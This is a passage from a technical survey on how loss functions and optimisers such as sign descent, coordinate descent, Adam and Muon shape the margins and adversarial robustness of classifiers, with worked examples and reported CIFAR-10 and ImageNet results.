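Penalising the logits, the network's raw outputs, has a similar effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) adds (λ/2)N(x)² to the logistic loss for each example, in place of the usual penalty on the weights. With λ = 0.01, the sum is lowest at a margin of about 3.4.

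With any of these losses, the parameters can converge to finite values, and the theorem about convergence to KKT points no longer applies. Vardi and colleagues use that theorem only for the exponential and logistic losses. Without it, the starting point may have a lasting effect on the parameters. Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a minimiser that depends on where it started.

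Escaping the theorem is not the same as escaping the fragile network, and the earlier dataset with d inputs along the coordinate axes shows why. The KKT conditions exclude the thresholded network there because they tie each neuron's bias to its weights, and much the same tie exists without them. A neuron's weights and bias affect the output only through w·x + b, so whenever an example changes the weight vector by c·xᵢ, it changes the bias by the same number c. This is true of every loss computed from the network's outputs on the training inputs. Starting from weights and biases near zero, gradient descent therefore can't reach the thresholded network with any such loss. (Other robust networks might still be within reach.)

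It can also be impossible for gradient flow to leave the fragile network. Suppose training starts from the class-average network, in the form that is a KKT point, with all its parameters shrunk by a common factor. Every example then has the same output margin, so a loss that depends only on the output margin gives every example the same weight. By the KKT conditions, the resulting update is parallel to the parameter vector. Gradient flow therefore only scales the network up. This growth stops at a margin of 1 with the square and hinge losses, 2.9 with label smoothing and 3.4 with the logit penalty, and it never stops with the exponential loss or 1/q. The robust radius stays at 1 throughout, for every d.

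That is a special starting point, but with ordinary small random weights all the outputs also begin near zero, so the square, hinge, logistic and exponential losses all weight the examples about equally in the first steps. If those steps turn the neurons towards the class averages, as they seem to in the analysis by Li and colleagues, a different loss would probably change the neurons' speed more than their direction.

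The one positive theorem for the square loss comes from *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It covers two-layer ReLU networks so wide that training barely moves the individual weights, which makes the network behave much like a linear model with fixed features (the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, regime). If the two classes are a positive distance apart, with high probability the trained network classifies everything correctly and its decision boundary stays at least some constant distance C from all the data, however many examples there are.

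The theorem doesn't specify how large C is or how it compares with the best possible distance. A class-average network on K orthogonal patterns of length 1 has a radius of 1/√K, which is also a positive constant when K is fixed, so the guarantee is compatible with feature averaging. The theorem also doesn't show that the logistic loss would do worse under the same conditions.

Nobody appears to have proved that changing only the loss on unperturbed inputs lets gradient descent escape the non-robust solution in the clustered setting. The proofs of escape by Li and colleagues and by Min and Vidal change the labels or the activation function instead. Nobody seems to have proved that such an escape is impossible in general either, and the two arguments above fall well short of doing so.

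### Penalising large logits

The logit penalty is meant to reduce gradient starvation, which occurs when one easily learned feature is enough to classify the training examples. As the margins on those examples grow, the loss flattens, and other useful features receive too little gradient to be learned. This matters for robustness because a network that relies on one feature fails wherever that feature is missing or misleading.

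In the analysis behind the penalty, features interact during training, and the strong ones hold back the weak ones. Penalising the logits removes the interaction term, so each feature is learned independently of the others, which is why the method is called spectral decoupling. It has had some use in practice. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), for example, tries values of λ between 0.1 and 0.000001 and a version that pulls the logits towards a chosen number instead of zero.

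Feature averaging is a different failure, because the class-average network already uses every pattern in its class equally. A penalty that makes the network learn more features therefore does not address it. "Decoupling" here refers to the speed at which features are learned, whereas Li and colleagues use "feature decoupling" to mean giving each pattern its own neuron. The penalty might well help against perturbations that exploit a single dominant feature, but that would need a separate test under strong attacks.

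### Stopping early

If the limit of training is fragile, one option is to stop training early. For linear classifiers this tends to reduce robustness, because the limit is the most robust solution in ℓ2 distance. In the dataset with 1,000 copies of one point, the distance from the boundary to the single example changes as follows during training with the exponential loss.

| Training time | Distance to the single example |
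|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0.71 |

At time 1 the classifier is about as fragile as the one the loss 1/q produces in the limit. Ji and colleagues showed that stopping late gives roughly the same direction as training with a very weak penalty on the weights, but they left open what stopping very early does for general losses.

Early stopping is more likely to help with networks, because the limit of training may be less robust than the networks that come before it. But the finite-time theorem of Li and colleagues leaves little chance of this in their setting, since feature averaging appears early in training and lasts for a very long time. They also remark that it may occur in solutions that are still far from any KKT point. Early stopping would help only if the network became accurate before its neurons turned into averages, and in their setting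 the network seems to become accurate because its neurons turn into averages. The case against early stopping is even clearer for the shrunken class-average network, because its radius is the same throughout training.

### Square loss against cross-entropy in image classifiers

Image classifiers usually have more than two classes and one logit for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, and with two classes it reduces to the logistic loss on the difference between the logits.

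Hu and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and changed only the loss. Their square loss pulls the outputs for each class towards a fixed target vector, and the targets are spaced as far apart as possible. For each combination, they used the better of two settings of step size and batch size and averaged five runs. They attacked the networks with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, a quarter of the usual test size, with cross-entropy before the arrow and square loss after it.

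| Data and network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.2 → 95.0 | 8.8 → 30.5 | 2.7 → 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | 93.9 → 95.0 | 1.0 → 37.5 | 0.3 → 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.8 → 78.9 | 2.3 → 13.8 | 1.0 → 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | 77.9 → 79.7 | 0.8 → 6.5 | 0.4 → 2.7 |

The square loss improves accuracy under AutoAttack by one to five points at a very small perturbation size. The gain looks much larger under PGD, but for the second network, accuracy under the two attacks differs by 32 percentage points, so PGD must have missed adversarial perturbations for at least 32% of the test images. Under AutoAttack, every network scores below 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at the usual 8/255.

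Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far from robust. They also explain that an attacker maximising the square loss on a correctly classified image may increase it just by making the outputs larger, without changing the predicted class. They therefore attacked with cross-entropy, and also with a loss based on the angle between the output and its target, which rarely did better. They suggest that the difficulty of attacking through the square loss may be an advantage in defence, but it only obstructs certain attacks, and the AutoAttack column suggests that it gives little protection.

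The square loss did somewhat better when combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 37.1% to 40.5% in one configuration and from 41.9% to 44.8% in another. A gain of about three points may be worth having, but nearly all of the robustness in these experiments comes from the perturbed training inputs.

### Losses that enlarge the input-space margin

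The losses so far act on the output margin. A more direct approach is to put the distance to the decision boundary into the loss. That distance is too hard to compute exactly in a deep network, so Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimated it by treating the network as linear around each input. For two classes and ℓ2 perturbations, the estimate for a correctly classified input is

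q / ‖∇ₓN(x)‖₂,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The loss is max(0, γ − estimate), where γ is the distance that training should achieve. Multiplying the outputs by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so inflating them doesn't lower this loss.

The linear approximation is the weak point. Here is how the estimate compares with the true robust radius for the networks from the previous section at d = 100, taking the slope of a ReLU exactly at its threshold to be zero.

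| Network | Estimated distance | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-bias | 10 | 1.40 |
| Class-average | 1.41 | 1 |

The estimate correctly shows that the class-average network is fragile. But the estimate is twice as high for the zero-bias network as for the thresholded one, because the neurons that an attack would switch on are inactive at the original input and so don't contribute to the gradient.

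In principle, this loss also breaks the link between weights and biases that prevents gradient descent from reaching the thresholded network, because reducing the denominator changes a neuron's weights without changing its bias. To save memory and time, however, Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant when they computed the updates, which restores the link. This shortcut also means that, for the shrunken class-average network, the updates again only enlarge the parameters and the estimated distance never improves. They found that the shortcut made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

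They tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They applied the loss at several layers as well as at the input and added a small amount of cross-entropy. On MNIST, applying the loss at all layers worked better than applying it at the input alone. On ImageNet, each training step took about 1.6 times as long as with cross-entropy, and clean accuracy was the same, at 78%.

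The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the input gradient, and a version that repeats the step. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1 (about 25/255), the ImageNet network trained with the new loss kept 44% accuracy under the single-step attack, compared with 33% for cross-entropy. On MNIST, the best network trained with the new loss scored 90% on perturbations made for a different network, compared with 67% for cross-entropy.

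These figures are weak evidence about robust accuracy as researchers now measure it. The attack must have been weak, because an undefended ImageNet network still classified a third of images correctly at three times the usual perturbation size. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks fell to zero by 4/255. Elsayed and colleagues did show that their networks resist crude perturbations better and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, are less affected by wrong training labels.

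### A replacement for softmax cross-entropy

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, made a more ambitious attempt. They argued that cross-entropy scatters the training examples in feature space, meaning the space of the values that the last hidden layer computes. Only differences between logits matter to the softmax, so features can always lower the loss by moving further out. Since robust classification seems to need more data than ordinary classification, Pang and colleagues wanted the features of each class packed densely together. They fixed one centre per class in advance, with the centres as far apart as possible, and trained the network to minimise

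½‖z − μ_y‖²,

where z is the feature vector of an input and μ_y the centre of its class. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

On CIFAR-10, the new loss barely reduced clean accuracy (92.7%, against 92.9% with cross-entropy). Under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, the network trained with it kept 24.8% robust accuracy, compared with 3.6% for the one trained with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by adapting their attacks to the new loss and by running an attack that needs no gradients. Robust accuracy under the gradient-free attack fell from 57% to 37% as they gave it more computation. They read this as convergence towards the PGD result, but the attack could equally have still been improving.

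Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined the network in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper had no such analysis. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's section on adaptive attacks, though the attacks there clearly weren't strong enough.

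They first looked at the logits, which in this network are the negative distances to the centres. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200. After the softmax, a wrong class has a probability of about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10^(−45), so the probability becomes exactly zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy can vanish too. This is the gradient masking through output scale described earlier.

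Dividing all the logits by 100 would raise the probability of each wrong class to around 6%. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, robust accuracy dropped from 24% to 18%. This division doesn't change any predictions, so part of the reported robustness was an artefact. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack addresses this problem by including a loss that is a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them.

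Scale was only part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and altered each image to move its features directly towards the centre of a wrong class, trying each wrong class in turn. This simpler attack reduced robust accuracy to less than 0.5% at essentially the same perturbation size. The new loss had arranged the features in dense clusters as intended, but small changes to an image could still move its features from one cluster to another.

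## Changing the optimiser in linear classifiers

Replacing gradient descent with another optimiser changes which norm ends up small, whereas replacing one exponential-tailed loss with another preserves gradient descent's bias towards small ℓ2 norms. Steering is best understood for linear classifiers, because the theory predicts exactly which perturbations the trained classifier will resist best.

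### Distance to the boundary in any norm

Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector w gets x right. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, and the answer can flip only once that change is as large as |w·x|. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1 in the attacker's norm. An attacker with a budget of r can therefore change the output by at most r‖w‖*, and the distance from x to the boundary is

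|w·x| / ‖w‖*.

What the dual norm is depends on the best way to spend the budget:

- In ℓ2, the best perturbation runs parallel to w and changes the output by r‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.
- In ℓ∞, the attacker may change every coordinate by r. Shifting each one against the sign of its weight changes the output by r‖w‖₁.
- In ℓ1, the changes to all coordinates share one budget. Spending it all on the coordinate with the largest weight changes the output by r‖w‖∞.

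If a linear classifier's smallest output margin is 1, the nearest training example lies 1/‖w‖* from the boundary. Among classifiers with this margin, the most robust against ℓ∞ perturbations is therefore the one whose weights have the smallest ℓ1 norm, and the most robust against ℓ1 perturbations is the one whose weights have the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

### Steepest descent

Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ moves w by the step size times the vector v that minimises

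∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖².

The first term decreases as the step reduces the loss more, and the second increases with the step's length. With the ℓ2 norm, the solution is v = −∇L(w), which is gradient descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, a step has the same length whether it changes one weight or all of them by a given amount, so the solution is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. With the ℓ1 norm, the solution changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent.

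Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, on separable data with the exponential loss, each of these methods maximises the margin relative to its own norm. From any starting point, and with small enough steps, the smallest output margin divided by ‖w‖ tends to γ, the largest value that any classifier can achieve. This result was already known for coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which also describes AdaBoost, a classic method that adds up many simple classifiers.

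The proof is short when the steps are infinitely small. Let u be a weight vector of norm 1 whose output margins are all at least γ. Moving w along u raises every output margin at a rate of at least γ, which lowers the exponential loss L at a rate of at least γL per unit of distance. Moving in the steepest direction lowers it at least as fast. After w has moved a distance S, the loss is therefore at most L₀e^(−γS), where L₀ is its starting value. No single example's loss e^(−q) exceeds the total, so every output margin q is at least γS − ln L₀. The norm ‖w‖ is at most S plus its starting value, so the ratio of the smallest output margin to ‖w‖ approaches γ as S grows.

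*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined this theorem with the distance formula, which was already known in robust optimisation. Together, they imply that an optimiser that keeps one norm of w small produces the classifier most robust to perturbations measured in the dual norm.

| Optimiser | Norm of w that it keeps small | Attack that it resists best |
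|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |

Training with sign descent spreads the weight over many coordinates, which helps an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change all the coordinates of the input at once. The last two rows are easy to swap by mistake because the fast gradient sign method, a standard ℓ∞ attack, changes the input by the same rule that sign descent uses to change the weights.

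### An example with two points

The training points (2, 1), labelled +1, and (−2, −1), labelled −1, impose the same constraint on the weights, 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent always moves along (2, 1), and its limit, rescaled to give output margins of 1, is (0.4, 0.2). The gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂, so coordinate descent changes only w₁ and ends at (0.5, 0). Sign descent raises both weights equally and ends at (⅓, ⅓). The distances from either point to the three boundaries are as follows.

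| Optimiser | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Sign descent | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Each optimiser gives the more robust classifier in only one column. The classifier from coordinate descent ignores the second coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker gains nothing by changing it and has to shift the first by 2. The classifier from sign descent depends on x₁ + x₂, so an ℓ∞ attacker can move (2, 1) to the boundary by lowering both coordinates by 1.5. An ℓ1 attacker needs a1 perturbation of size 3, because the ℓ1 norm adds the changes to the two coordinates.

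### How the gaps grow with dimension

The differences are modest in two dimensions but can become very large in higher dimensions. Suppose the input labelled +1 has a first coordinate of 10 followed by a hundred coordinates of 1, and the input labelled −1 is its negative.

| Optimiser | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 20 | **14.1** | 1.8 |
| Coordinate descent | 10 | 10 | **10** |
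| Sign descent | **110** | 10.9 | 1.1 |

Gradient descent gives the hundred small coordinates half of the output margin between them. This is harmless in ℓ2, but it lets an ℓ∞ attacker flip the prediction by changing each coordinate by less than 2. With 10,000 small coordinates and a first coordinate of 100, the ℓ∞ distance is 100 for coordinate descent and still just under 2 for gradient descent, and the gap grows like √d.

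Gradient descent always achieves at least 1/√d of the best possible distance against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, which is at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm. Coordinate descent under an ℓ1 attack and sign descent under an ℓ∞ attack can fall short by a factor of nearly d. By this measure, gradient descent is the safest of the three if the attack is unknown.

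Faghri and colleagues tested the correspondence on random data. They drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, labelled them with a random linear classifier, and varied the number of examples from 100 down to about three. They trained for 10,000 steps with three random seeds and looked for the largest perturbation size at which every training point kept its label. The predicted optimiser did best against each attack. Coordinate descent ended slightly short of the optimum that a convex solver found, because it converges slowly.

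The gaps between optimisers widened as the number of examples fell. Fewer examples mean fewer constraints, so the solution depends more on the optimiser. With a single Gaussian input in 100 dimensions, the formulas above give typical ℓ∞ distances of about 2.7 for coordinate descent, 1.25 for gradient descent and 0.8 for sign descent.

### Linear convolutional networks

The architecture can change the relevant norm even if the optimiser stays the same. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the first layer slides a filter w₁ across the input and the second layer takes a weighted sum of the results. With no activation function between the layers, the network is still a linear classifier, whose weight vector w is the convolution of the two layers' weights. But gradient descent updates the layers' weights instead of w.

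A convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so at each frequency the coefficient of w is the product of one coefficient from each layer (up to a constant). If two factors a and b have a product of size p, ½(a² + b²) is smallest when both have size √p, and its value is then p. Keeping the ℓ2 norm of the layers' weights small therefore amounts to keeping the ℓ1 norm of w's Fourier coefficients small. Gunasekar and co-authors had proved that gradient descent does this for almost all separable datasets, under conditions on the step size and convergence.

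Faghri and colleagues used duality to conclude that the trained network is as robust as a linear classifier can be to perturbations with a limit on every Fourier coefficient. Any perturbation that fools it must exceed that limit, r, at one frequency or more. In 100 dimensions, changing a single coordinate by c adds only c/10 to each coefficient, so a one-coordinate attack needs a change of at least 10r. A regular ripple across the whole input is concentrated in one frequency, so it reaches the limit at a height of only 0.2r. If w responds to that frequency alone, the ripple is enough to fool the network. With more than two layers, the guarantee is only of a point that meets first-order conditions, much as it is for ReLU networks.

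In their experiment, a two-layer linear convolutional network approached the predicted robustness but had not quite reached it when training stopped. They also used the idea to build an attack that limits only the Fourier coefficients, and tested it on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. At a limit of 20/255 per coefficient, the attack removed nearly all the networks' accuracy. This result isn't directly comparable with the usual tests, because if the Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, a perturbation with every coefficient at 20/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.3, almost nine times the usual ℓ2 test size. It still suggests that the guarantee for linear convolutional networks doesn't carry over to deep nonlinear ones in any strong form.

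### Losses, step sizes and speed

The correspondence holds only when the data are separable. If the two classes overlap, the logistic loss usually has a single finite minimum, and any optimiser that converges to it produces the same classifier.

It also needs a loss without a finite minimum. With the square loss, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but steepest descent in another norm does not always find the exact fit that is smallest in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found a counterexample with two inputs in three dimensions, which holds even with infinitely small steps. Changing the loss as well can therefore remove the benefit of changing the optimiser.

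Step sizes also affect which solution an optimiser reaches. Coordinate descent that always chooses the step size that minimises the loss can take infinitely long steps and end in a direction that doesn't maximise the ℓ1 margin. AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by a running total of its past gradients, doesn't maximise the margin in any fixed norm. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that these totals stay bounded on separable data, so AdaGrad's limit can depend on the starting point and the step size.

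Even when the conditions hold, convergence is slow. Nacson and colleagues showed that with fixed step sizes, the margin of any steepest descent method approaches its maximum at the same 1/log t rate as gradient descent. As the proof above indicates, this is because the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the distance travelled, and w slows down as the gradient vanishes. Dividing each step by the current loss compensates for this slowdown. If the step sizes also shrink like 1/√t, the guaranteed rate improves to (log t)/√t, again in any norm. Between step 10,000 and step 100 million, the 1/log t rate halves the shortfall, while the improved rate divides it by 50.

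### A dial between two norms

Practical versions of sign descent often divide each weight's gradient g by |g| + ε, where ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁸ that prevents division by zero. While |g| is much larger than ε, this gives a sign step. Once |g| is much smaller than ε, it gives g/ε, which is a gradient descent step. In the two-point example, the switch happens when the output margins reach about 20. A training run can begin as sign descent and then move towards the ℓ2 solution.

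In *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used ε to control which classifier training approaches. They shrank ε during training in proportion to e^(−κS), where S is the sum of the step sizes so far, and proved for the exponential loss that κ determines the limit. The limit is close to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier when κ is near zero, and approaches the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier as κ approaches the best achievable ℓ∞ margin. That margin is 3 in the two-point example, and setting κ to 11/6 gives weights in the ratio 4 to 3. The distances are then 2.75 in ℓ1, 2.20 in ℓ2 and 1.57 in ℓ∞, each between the values for gradient descent and sign descent. The theorem covers only full-batch training.

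### Mini-batches and momentum

Most training computes each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random part of the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that gradient descent keeps its ℓ2 bias at any batch size. Over one pass through the data, the mini-batch gradients add up to roughly the full gradient. The signs of those gradients don't add up in this way, so sign descent can fail badly with mini-batches.

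Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give a family of two-point examples, one of which has (1, −½) labelled +1 and (½, −1) labelled −1. The weight vector (1, 1) classifies both points correctly, and full-batch sign descent from zero moves in that direction immediately. If training uses one point at a time, each step on the first point adds a multiple of (1, −1) and each step on the second adds a multiple of (−1, 1). The weight vector therefore remains a multiple of (1, −1) whatever the step sizes or the order, and no such vector classifies both points correctly. More generally, they found that without momentum, their worst-case guarantee for steepest descent with normalised steps holds only for full batches.

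Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average, in which the previous average has weight β and the new gradient has weight 1 − β. If β is close to 1, the average covers many mini-batches and its sign is usually that of the full gradient. Let m be the number of mini-batches in one pass and R a bound on the ℓ1 norm of the inputs. Li, Tang and Zou proved that the normalised margin eventually reaches at least

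γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R,

provided that this is positive. The second term vanishes for full batches (m = 1) and shrinks as β approaches 1. It is also very pessimistic. With ten mini-batches and γ equal to a tenth of R, the bound is positive only if β exceeds 0.99995, whereas 0.9 is a common choice.

Their experiments needed much less momentum. They trained a linear classifier on 200 points in ten classes, using ℓ2 steps of a set length and mini-batches of 20. Without momentum, training missed the max-margin solution. Momentum with β = 0.5 brought it closer, and β = 0.99 was enough to reach it. However, increasing β slows the guaranteed convergence by a factor that grows with m/(1 − β).

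Variance reduction is an alternative that removes the dependence on batch size. It computes the full gradient once at the start of each pass and uses it to correct every mini-batch gradient. Li, Tang and Zou proved that this recovers the full-batch margin exactly for any batch size, with or without momentum, though the guaranteed rate is even slower.

Without either remedy, training on one example at a time can succeed and still have a different bias. Li, Tang and Zou proved that when each class lies along its own axis, sign descent trained this way classifies everything correctly, but its limiting direction depends on how many examples each class has and not on how close they are to the boundary. The examples nearest the boundary, which most need protection, therefore get no extra weight. Baek and colleagues showed that Adam, which also rescales each weight's gradient, can switch from maximising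 the ℓ∞ margin to maximising the ℓ2 margin on some datasets when the batch size is one.

### Unknown attacks and new inputs

Choosing the right optimiser requires knowing in advance which norm the attacker will use. An attacker who sees the finished classifier can pick the norm it is least robust to. In the 101-dimensional example, switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent raises the ℓ∞ distance from 1.8 to 10 but halves the ℓ1 distance.

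The guarantees also ensure correct answers only near the training points and, as Faghri and colleagues note, leave accuracy on new inputs open. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) examined that question for classifiers with the largest possible margin under perturbation. Their error bounds suggest that whether a small ℓ1 norm is best on new inputs under ℓ∞ attacks depends on how many coordinates matter.

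Suppose inputs have 10,000 dimensions and some true weight vector w° labels every input correctly even after an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r. Apart from a term common to both, the bound is proportional to 4.45‖x‖∞‖w°‖₁ + r‖w°‖₁ for the classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin, and to ‖x‖₂‖w°‖₂ + 100r‖w°‖₂ for the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, where x is the largest input in the relevant norm. If only one coordinate determines the label but every coordinate of every input is ±1, the values at r = 0.5 are about 5 for ℓ1 and 150 for ℓ2. If every coordinate of w° is ±1 and each input has only 100 non-zero coordinates, also ±1, the values at r = 0.005 are about 44,600 for ℓ1 and 1,050 for ℓ2. These upper bounds don't prove which classifier is better, but they suggest that in the second case gradient descent may be more robust on new inputs, even against the attack for which coordinate descent is optimal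 on the training points.

Faghri and colleagues argue from their results that linear models are not inherently vulnerable to adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of such examples suggests. However, how robust a linear model can be depends on the data. In the earlier dataset with d inputs along the coordinate axes, each example constrains a different weight, and gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all reach the same classifier. Its ℓ2 robust radius is as small as the class-average network's, and no linear classifier has a larger one on this dataset.

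## Changing the optimiser in neural networks

In a linear classifier, the optimiser's norm applies to the same weights that multiply the input, so keeping that norm small also limits how far a perturbation can move the output. In a neural network, the norm covers the parameters of all the layers, and the effect of a perturbation depends on how those layers transform the input. Two networks whose parameters have the same norm can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

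Part of the linear result also holds for neural networks, as a lower bound on robustness. If the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network have an ℓ1 norm of A, the network's output can change by at most |v₁|‖w₁‖₁ + … + |vₖ|‖wₖ‖₁ per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and this sum is at most (A/2)². If every output margin is at least 1, every training example therefore has an ℓ∞ robust radius of at least 4/A². Coordinate descent favours a small ℓ1 norm, so it tends to raise a lower bound on ℓ∞ robustness, as it does for linear classifiers.

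However, the bound can be far too low. For the dataset with inputs along the coordinate axes and d = 100, it guarantees a radius of 0.05 for the class-average network and 0.00008 for the thresholded network. Their true ℓ∞ radii are 0.1 and 5, so the less robust network has the better guarantee.

### Steepest descent in homogeneous networks

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm. They assume a homogeneous network, an exponential-tailed loss, infinitely small steps, and a training loss that at some point drops below a threshold (1 for the exponential loss). Under these assumptions, every limit point of the parameters' direction is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, with the optimiser's norm ‖θ‖ in place of the ℓ2 norm. They did not prove that the direction converges.

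They also proved that a smoothed margin, M/‖θ‖^L, never decreases after that point. Here L is the degree of homogeneity and M is minus the logarithm of the exponential loss. When the margins are large, M is close to the smallest output margin. Scaling up the parameters raises M at a rate of at least LM/‖θ‖ per unit of distance. The steepest direction raises M at least as fast, while ‖θ‖ grows by at most one per unit of distance, so the smoothed margin can't fall.

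*Flavors of Margin* measured these margins and accuracy on new inputs, but not adversarial robustness. One experiment trained wider two-layer networks on labels from a small sparse network. Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent each achieved the largest margin in their own norm, and coordinate descent tended to be the most accurate on new inputs. But switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent only after the network classified every training example correctly gave little of that benefit. Much of the optimiser's effect on accuracy therefore seems to arise early, before the phase that the theorem describes. The same could be true of robustness, since feature averaging also begins in the first steps of training.

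### How Adam and Muon update the weights

Adam is the standard optimiser for many large networks. For each parameter θ with gradient g, it keeps two running averages, m and s, which both start at zero. Step t works as follows.

1. Update the average gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Update the average squared gradient: s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Correct for the zero start by computing m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝ = s/(1 − β₂ᵗ).
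4. Change the parameter: θ ← θ − ηm̂/(√ŝ + ε).

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If all three are zero, the update is ηg/|g|, which is sign descent.

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix W as a whole. With gradient matrix G, each step works as follows.

1. Update the average gradient: M ← βM + (1 − β)G.
2. Factor it as M = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M stretches vectors in each direction.
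3. Change the weights: W ← W − ηUVᵀ. This replaces every nonzero singular value with 1.

Implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which use matrix multiplications. Apart from the averaging, Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Practitioners often train biases and other non-matrix parameters with Adam.

These methods treat neurons differently. Suppose two neurons each have two input weights, and gradient descent would move the first along (3, 1) and the second along (1, 3). Sign descent would move both along (1, 1), which removes the difference between their directions. Muon would move the first along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), which increases the difference. Muon would make the same update even if the gradient descent directions were as similar as (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1).

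If the two coordinates represent two patterns of the same class, Muon's update pushes the neurons towards feature decoupling, but only while the neurons' gradients differ. If both directions are (2, 2), Muon moves both neurons along (½, ½). Neurons with equal output weights that respond to the same training examples have identical gradients, so Muon can't separate them.

### The limits of Adam and Muon

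In February 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extended the theory to both optimisers. It proved that Adam's limit is a KKT point for the ℓ∞ norm, and that Muon's is a KKT point for the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. If Muon trains the weight matrices and Adam trains the remaining parameters, the norm is the larger of that spectral norm (times a constant that depends on the two learning rates) and the largest absolute value among the parameters Adam trains.

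The assumptions are stronger than those for steepest descent. The network must be differentiable in its parameters, which rules out ReLU but allows its square. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1) but still sum to infinity. The parameters' direction must converge to one with a positive margin. The proofs also assume infinitely small steps and full batches, and set Adam's ε to zero.

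Networks trained to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even behaved as the theory predicted. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins. ReLU networks gave similar results, though the theorem doesn't cover them. The paper lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

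Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed in *Watch Your Step* that results for Adam depend strongly on the assumed learning rate. They found three regimes for learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 is a constant rate.

| Learning rate | Range of α for three layers | Limit of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | below −0.67 | KKT point for the ℓ∞ norm (differentiable networks) |
| Moderate decay | −0.67 to −0.17 | The same, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries |
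| Slow decay or constant | above −0.17 | KKT point for a weighted ℓ2 norm that depends on the training run |

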